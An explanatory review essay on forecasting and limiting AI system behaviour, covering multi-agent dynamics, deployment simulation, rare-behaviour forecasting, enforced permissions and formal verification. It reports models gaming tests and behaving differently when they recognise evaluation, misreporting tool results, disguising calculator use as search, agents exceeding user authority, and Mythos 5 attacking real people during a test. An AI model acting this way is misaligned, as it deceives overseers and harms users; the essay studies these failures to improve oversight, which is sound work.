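In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (August 2026), Li, Huo and Johnson studied influence in a much simpler system: two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. One copy sent messages to the other for 200 rounds without reading the replies. A program classed each round's output as D (the researchers' label), a failed attempt, or neither.

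At the lowest level of randomness, about 4% of the sender's output fell into class D, the same as when either copy ran alone. The listener's share was about 25%, so it had neither copied the sender nor kept its own earlier behaviour. When the copies switched roles, their results switched too, and when both listened, both produced more class D output.

Messages recorded from a third copy worked as well as a live exchange, but giving the listener more of its own earlier text had little effect. An engineer could therefore test an agent that only receives messages by sending it recorded ones. They would have to be in the right order, because in one example reversing five messages led to different answers.

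This is weak evidence about the office assistant. The model has 124 million parameters and no training in following instructions, and three classes capture little of what the text meant. The listener also failed to produce any usable text about 60 percentage points less often than the sender, so some of the change may be due only to it producing usable text more often.

### Groups that converge

Interaction can also make a group's behaviour narrower. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. They ran this three times with each of five models. The groups kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said changed less and less. On a scale where 0 means no difference in meaning, the last 500 rounds differed from the first ten by an average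 of only 0.192. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, varied more in meaning.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to prevent this, including different instructions, mixed groups of models and extra training for variety. None worked reliably. Raising the randomness of word choice to its highest setting increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but the range of meanings shrank. The extra training made separate runs more different from one another, but only because each run produced a different kind of nonsense.

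A group that stays near its starting point is easier to predict, at least roughly. A simple formula used the first 50 rounds to estimate how far each model would eventually drift, with an average error of 0.060. The standard deviation between the 15 runs was only 0.056, so if the formula was applied to the same runs, guessing 0.192 for every one would have been at least as accurate. The useful knowledge was how far such groups usually drift, which an engineer could learn by running a few of them.

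The convergence doesn't seem to require a group, since a single model that kept reading its own output also levelled off. Different models did not converge on the same outcome. These groups received no outside input, whereas the office assistant keeps receiving new emails. Even if engineers know that a conversation will stay on familiar subjects, they can't tell from that which account an agent will pay.

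Some groups of AI agents follow simple laws when choosing between options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), measured how the chance that an agent adopts an opinion depends on how many others hold it. The same S-shaped curve fitted groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Flint, Aiello and colleagues, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), studied models that had to coordinate on a choice and found that interaction could reverse the preference a model had alone. But above a certain group size, a formula with no random element predicted which choice the group would reach from a given starting point.

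A forecaster may also need to know more than the agents' opening statements. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) explains group discussions by giving each agent a hidden belief, which the researchers estimate. Opinions can move outside the range the agents first stated, but the group settles within the range of the hidden beliefs.

### Who communicates with whom

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that safety depends on which agents see one another's work, and in what order, rather than on the models' size or alignment. They had four agents, all using the same model, assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents had different roles, such as regulator and risk manager. Each read the earlier agents' opinions before giving its own, and the last one made the decision.

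Bajaj and colleagues tried all 24 orders in which four agents could take their turns. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of loans approved ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order alone. Larger models were also affected, although the paper gives their range as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. The pattern was partly predictable, because approvals were always lowest when the risk manager went first. An engineer can test all 24 orders, but this becomes impractical with more agents, since ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

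The same experiments also suggest that the choice of model matters. When the agents voted separately and another copy of the model made the final decision, the order no longer had any effect. In this arrangement, the small model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Only the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, distinguished between good and bad risks, approving 90% of applicants with good credit and 75% of those with poor credit. Claude Opus 5.5 also obeyed the rule in the same kind of team in which other models cheated. Engineers therefore need to test each model in the arrangement they plan to use.

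### Jams in simulated traffic

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the track. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), Qi and Guan repeated the experiment in a simulation where a language model chose each car's target speed every half second and ordinary software prevented collisions.

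Cars driven by fixed rules moved steadily at 7.81 metres per second. When the model drove all 22 cars, their average speed fell to 5.44 metres per second, and waves formed like those seen with human drivers. Every car had started at the same speed and spacing, but the model chose nine different target speeds within the first half second. These small differences closed some gaps, so cars braked sharply and forced those behind them to brake too. Random disturbances applied to the rule-driven cars did not produce comparable waves. Making the model's choices less random hardly helped.

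Qi and Guan then mixed the two kinds of car:

| Cars driven by the model, out of 22 | Runs | Runs that jammed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |

The study used one language model on one simulated track, and the rule-driven cars followed each other unusually closely, so the threshold of about five model-driven cars would probably be different on a real road. Tests of a single car would not have revealed a threshold. After seeing these runs, an engineer could confidently forecast a jam with six model-driven cars. With five, the same track and instructions could produce a jam or not, so the best forecast for the next run would be close to even odds.

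## How well developers forecast behaviour before release

Qi and Guan could forecast traffic jams because they could rerun the same cars on the same track. An AI company can't test a new model on future conversations, but it has records of last month's. If people keep asking for much the same things, the company can give the old requests to the new model, count how often it misbehaves, and expect a similar rate after release. This is the strongest case for useful prediction, because nobody has to understand how the model works or guess which requests will cause trouble.

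### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea on OpenAI's own models. They call it deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off just after a user's message.
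2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each listed kind occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another language model counted instances of each behaviour, following fixed written instructions.

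One of OpenAI's older test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. It shows how a new model handles hard requests, but not how often users will make them. To estimate from these older tests how often a new model would misbehave in real use, Williams and colleagues had to work out how test scores had related to actual rates of misbehaviour in only three earlier models.

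### What the simulation got right

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Nine of the behaviours also had Challenging Prompts, an older kind of test, so the researchers could compare the two methods over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

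Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The older tests found no such violations by any of the models, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the older tests on 16. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

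It also gave usable rate estimates, generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
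| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, misstatements about tools more than tripled from one model to the next. The method is useful because a developer running the simulation would have known about this increase before release.

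People outside OpenAI can use a weaker version of this method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts got the direction of change right 64% of the time. Outsiders also can't read the model's reasoning before it answers, which makes dishonesty harder to spot.

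### No overall gain over assuming no change

A developer can also forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this assumption.

The researchers had chosen their scoring rule in advance. If *p* is the forecast rate and *f* is the real one, the score for a behaviour is

−[*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)],

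and a lower score is better. The rule penalises forecasts that make the real outcome look improbable. On misstatements about tools, the simulation beat the assumption of no change by 0.00097. It lost 0.00100 on the untrue statements in the table's fourth row and another 0.00057 on the calculator trick. Over all 20 behaviours, the assumption of no change came out slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could easily explain.

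The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't pick the better method for each behaviour, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

The least accurate forecast was for the calculator trick, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

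The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Some rates were wrong even when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations in the simulation, so that the requests were the right ones. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a separate system that generated the simulated replies. OpenAI has since corrected that system, but a later forecast will have to test whether the correction was enough.

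Some of the error arose because the actual rate of a behaviour changed from week to week, even for a single model. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those months, which may explain part of this variation.

The researchers filed only their first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed new figures on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Afterwards they found that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 268. Before they corrected this and another error, the simulation had appeared more accurate than assuming no change.

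### Simulating a tool's reply

The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex. Agents like Codex and the office assistant are harder to simulate because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as a mailbox. If engineers connect the unreleased model to the real mailbox, it may send real emails, which could cause the harm the test was meant to forecast.

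Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. Whenever the new model made a tool call, the second model wrote what the tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result, including any temporary failure of a service
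- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another language model the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

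When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. Forecasting a new model is harder, because the original session is less useful once the new model does something the old one never did. Simulated results can also be plausible but wrong. For example, a simulated supplier file could look normal but contain the wrong account number, and the judge, which receives only text, might have no way to detect the error.

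### Models that recognise a test

Deployment simulation also reduces evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This problem affects most other tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each record as a test or as real use. They also checked whether GPT-5.2 had written in its reasoning that it was in a test, and whether it had reasoned about how others were overseeing it, which they call metagaming.

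| Measure | In older tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model writes that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about its overseers | 62–76% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The older tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations, presumably because real people had written the requests.

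In these measurements, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they aren't its own. Some evidence suggests this didn't matter for GPT-5.4, which mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies continuing GPT-5.2's conversations and in 2.2 of every 100,000 real replies. Neither figure includes cases where the model noticed it was in a test but didn't write that down.

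Newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

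A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so how much its behaviour changes matters more than how often it recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a tester using a task that Fable 5.2 could recognise as a test would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without such a cue.

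Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of being tested has influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Readers therefore don't know how far to adjust the other test results.

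Developers can't assume that a model always behaves better when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often argued on poor grounds that its targets were simulated and then attacked them, so in this case believing it was in a test went with worse behaviour. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains the change. If the newer models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

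### What a million clean trials allow

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour has the same probability *p* of occurring in every trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

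| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An engineer who has watched the office assistant pay 1,000 invoices correctly can't rule out 30 mistakes in the next 10,000. A million clean trials of a popular chatbot are compatible with 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and the leading models process billions of requests a day. These failure counts are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero.

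Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Running enough trials to rule out such failures would cost about as much as the deployment, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

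A request that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look harmless to a tester who sends it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply will show the behaviour in question.

Most requests have a negligible elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A larger set of requests is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues found that if the highest elicitation probability is written as 10^(−*k*), each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies *k* by roughly the same fraction.

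Suppose that among 100 requests the highest probability is typically 1 in 10,000, so *k* is 4, and that among 1,000 requests it is 1 in 1,000, so *k* is 3. The fraction is then 3/4, and one can continue the pattern:

| Number of requests | *k* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

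The researchers plot the ten highest values in the test on a scale where this pattern forms a straight line, then fit a line to them and extend it. Anthropic's *forecasting rare behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this to estimating how cold a lake is at depths that are hard to measure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests instead of just the riskiest. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because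 they make a model look safer than it is.

The method also worked on requests that weren't attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how strongly the worst sets would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Answers to such questions may not reflect what the model would do with real tools.

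A forecast of the single worst request can understate the danger. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, no single request looks alarming, but the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

Researchers tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had measured. They expect the pattern to continue to billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive. The forecast line also depends on ten data points, so another sample of requests could give a noticeably different forecast.

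### Reaching rare cases in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure rare behaviour without extending a line. They work towards it in stages, using a method that engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail:

1. Generate 1,000 prompts by a fixed random recipe, and score each reply for how severe the behaviour is.
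2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores, and treat the lowest of those scores as a bar.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the reply still clears the bar, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the level of interest.

About a tenth of each group passes the next bar, and multiplying the fractions that pass gives the overall probability. In one case, the researchers estimated how often Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, would get stuck repeating itself. They needed three bars, and 41% of the final group reached the target level, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 calls to the model, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two examples of the behaviour.

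The method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It gave a probability of about 2 in 10,000 that a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would exceed 6,000 tokens. It also produces prompts that cause the behaviour, and developers could use these to fix it.

The researchers measured only overlong and repetitive replies. The method requires behaviour that varies by degree, as both of these do. A payment to the wrong account either happens or doesn't, so the firm's engineer would first have to invent a score for how close the assistant came to making that mistake.

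The probability also depends heavily on how prompts are generated using a second language model's vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, changing the second model lowered the estimated chance of an overlong reply from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate rates in real use. In the four cases where they also sampled prompts directly, the two methods agreed, but nobody has checked their method on much rarer behaviour.

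### Behaviours that nobody has listed

These rates apply only to behaviours that somebody has already named, in use that resembles the sample, so they fall well short of covering everything a system will do. Williams and colleagues needed written instructions for recognising each behaviour, Jones and colleagues needed a test for a harmful answer, and Eshra and colleagues needed a score.

With deployment simulation, testers no longer have to imagine the situations a model will face, because users have already supplied them. Testers still have to notice unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the third step, the audit, is an attempt to automate this.

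In the period they studied, Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it detected the behaviour, so it would have done so before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. One success with a fairly common behaviour is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how reliable the audit is.

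The researchers also worked out how rare a new behaviour would have to be for the GPT-5.4 audit to miss it. They assumed that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 sampled conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The audit gives no assurance about rarer behaviours, and even a rate of 0.00286% would mean about 28,600 occurrences in a billion replies. The calculation fails if ten examples of a behaviour are not enough for the audit to identify it as misbehaviour.

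This is a particular risk with deception, because the programs that label the conversations often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect it. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

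Forecasts can also miss changes in how a model is used. A company may connect its model to a new service, or attackers may change their methods once they see what works. Jones and colleagues left such shifts for later research, and Williams and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Regenerating single replies would not have revealed cheating that spreads between agents, and no sample of ordinary conversations would have included the misconfigured hacking tests that Anthropic later investigated.

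Developers can reduce this gap by forecasting over shorter periods. The results from ChatGPT suggest that the most recent conversations are the best guide. A company can also repeat the count every week after release, but it is then partly observing behaviour rather than predicting it.

### Scoring developers' predictions

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, Chan proposed an experiment to help regulators and customers judge how far to trust a developer's forecasts. Starting from the tests a developer had submitted, a regulator would write a new and more varied set and describe it to the developer without letting it run the tests. The developer would predict whether the model would succeed at each one, and the regulator would then run the tests and mark the predictions.

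If a developer's forecasts were little better than chance, that would show the developer didn't know how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chance is an easy standard to beat. Someone tossing a coin to predict whether a model will pass each of 20 tests has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. But if the model passes 18, someone who predicts "yes" every time gets 90% right without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.4 looked impressive until the researchers compared it with the assumption of no change. Chan suggests comparing developers' forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

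The regulator would also have to decide how to treat overestimates and underestimates. Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but if only underestimates are penalised, developers will learn to overestimate everything. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction. He doubts whether requiring predictions would always be worthwhile, because a developer that is unsure how well its test results generalise could run a wider range of tests instead.

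*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* goes further and proposes that developers should have to pass a prediction test at regular points during training before they could continue. Its author no longer thinks that passing would be enough to show that a model is safe. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, an earlier discussion of the idea, argues that the most important prediction may be whether a model will turn against its developers once it has the chance, and that it is unclear why skill at predicting behaviour on ordinary tasks would carry over to that.

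Scoring also requires forecasts that events can contradict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in its hacking tests. It is hard to say how many incidents would have shown either rating to be wrong. OpenAI's forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies was bad, but because it was a number, the researchers could measure the error and look for its cause.

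## Limiting what a system can do instead of predicting it

Even a well-tested forecast misses some of a system's behaviour. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the system can do, since they don't need to foresee an action that other software will block. This works only for effects they can control from outside the model.

### An instruction and an enforced limit

The firm could try to stop the office assistant from paying without permission by adding "do not pay without approval" to its standing instructions. Alternatively, it could have the payment service handle every request like this:

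1. The assistant sends a tool call with an account number and an amount.
2. The service looks for an approval of exactly that payment, which only an employee can record.
3. If there is one, the service pays. If not, it refuses and returns a message.

The written instruction may drop out of the prompt, as Summer Yue's apparently did, or lose its effect after a few turns, as the reminders to Mythos 5 did. If the assistant breaks the rule on one payment in 1,000, the firm should expect about ten unapproved payments in 10,000, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

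The payment service guarantees that no unapproved payment goes through, whatever the model produces, as long as the service's code works, the service is the only route to the money, and the assistant can't record approvals itself. The engineer still can't predict which invoices the assistant will try to pay or what it will write to the printer after a refusal.

A limit can also cap a loss without preventing it. If the service can't pay out more than 2,000 euros a day, the firm can lose at most 10,000 euros in payments over five days, whatever the service does.

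### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how well agents stay within their users' instructions when nothing enforces them. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and developed 286 test tasks from them. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, an agent is allowed to consult a forum about a programming error, and it finds the right fix but also posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code.

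The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, although every task could be finished without doing so. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Most violations occurred in runs where the agent completed its task, so an engineer who checked only for task completion would have missed them.

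| Condition | Exceeded authority | Compared with | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| The forbidden action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Someone has planted a malicious instruction | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure, such as a vague request | 23.5% |
| The agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | It didn't ask | 21.6% |

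Chance could explain the differences in the first two rows. The third row suggests that defending an agent against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved. The fourth row doesn't prove that asking helps, because the agents chose when to ask.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone too far, so the 19.2% figure is not a rate for everyday use. They also counted only the actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. Most importantly, they deliberately left out access controls to see what the agents would do without them. A read-only forum account would have prevented the post even if the model had attempted it.

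### Working back from losses

Engineers still have to decide which limits to set. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose starting with the losses that people want to avoid. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Leveson helped to develop and that engineers use in aviation:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, directly or indirectly.
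2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Trace which actions by the agent could cause that loss.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and state a requirement for each.
5. Turn the requirements into exact rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may call its tools.

Their example is a calendar assistant that can list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that conflicts with her meeting with Bob. The assistant offers to move the meeting, she agrees, and its email to Bob mentions the appointment. Each tool has worked correctly, and nobody has attacked the system.

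The user values her privacy, so the loss is that someone learns private information about her. An email can cause this by including details of an event to which the recipient isn't invited. Emails must therefore contain only the essential details of the event that has changed. Stated exactly, the rule is that an event's details, and anything derived from them, are private from people who aren't attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.

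Software outside the agent then checks each tool call before it takes effect. When the calendar returns the appointment, the software labels it as private. In the strictest version, the software gives the same label to everything the model writes after reading the appointment, because the model may have drawn on it. The software therefore blocks the email to Bob. The engineer doesn't have to predict the model's wording or write a program that recognises embarrassing appointments.

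But Bob still needs to know that the meeting has moved, and a second rule requires an email to every attendee after a change. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, so that it has nothing private to disclose. They sort rules into four groups:

| What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Blocks the action | Private details in an email |
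| Requires the action | An email to each attendee after a change |
| Allows it without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Asks the user | An email that may need to include private information |

The researchers tested the idea with Alloy, a program that checks every possible run of a simplified design up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the design without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on real agents. The rules also depend on correct labels, and an outside company that supplies a tool might label its data wrongly.

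This approach requires engineers to list every loss instead of every behaviour. That list is usually shorter, since "someone learns about her illness" covers many messages. Engineers can still leave out a loss, or a tool that could cause it. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to state precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do.

### Proofs about ordinary code

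The payment service is also a program and may have bugs. Engineers can test for them or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification for every input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular program.

Until recently, formal verification was rare because it took so much work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that it is correct has about 165,000. After one feature was added, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Amazon verified the program that decides who may do what in its cloud, which is the same kind of job as approving payments. Its engineers reported that the proofs became more fragile as the code grew, and that this delayed releases.

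Language models have reduced the work of formal verification because they can write the proofs. A separate, conventional program checks each step, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't get a false proof accepted, as Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025). Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who had largely given up on formal methods, considers the models of late 2025 a turning point.

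Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 points where other software can pass data to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the code finishes without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

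Writing the specification is now the harder part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to express in formal language the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The paper also cites tests in which leading models wrote descriptions of existing software. Nearly all of the descriptions were valid formal language, but they scored only about 46% for matching what the code did.

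Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts. But Donaldson makes the same point, and it applies to the payment service. If the specification requires approval for every payment but leaves out refunds, the assistant can still send money out as a refund, even if the proof is correct.

Proofs about parts of a system also don't cover the rest. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a system that had a bug even though specialists had verified some of its components.

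### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation, so engineers can prove some things about it as well. One is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the answer. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a tolerance *ε*, the claim is that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in which each number differs from the one in *x* by at most *ε*.

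If *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, a proof of this claim covers every slightly lighter or darker version of it, including those nobody has tested.

One method tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose a simplified network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and each may shift by up to 0.1. One unit calculates *x* + *y* and another calculates *x* − *y*, so each result may shift by up to 0.2. The next unit adds the two results to get 2*x*, which can shift by only 0.2. But the method keeps only the ranges, so it adds them and gets a possible shift of 0.4. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything.

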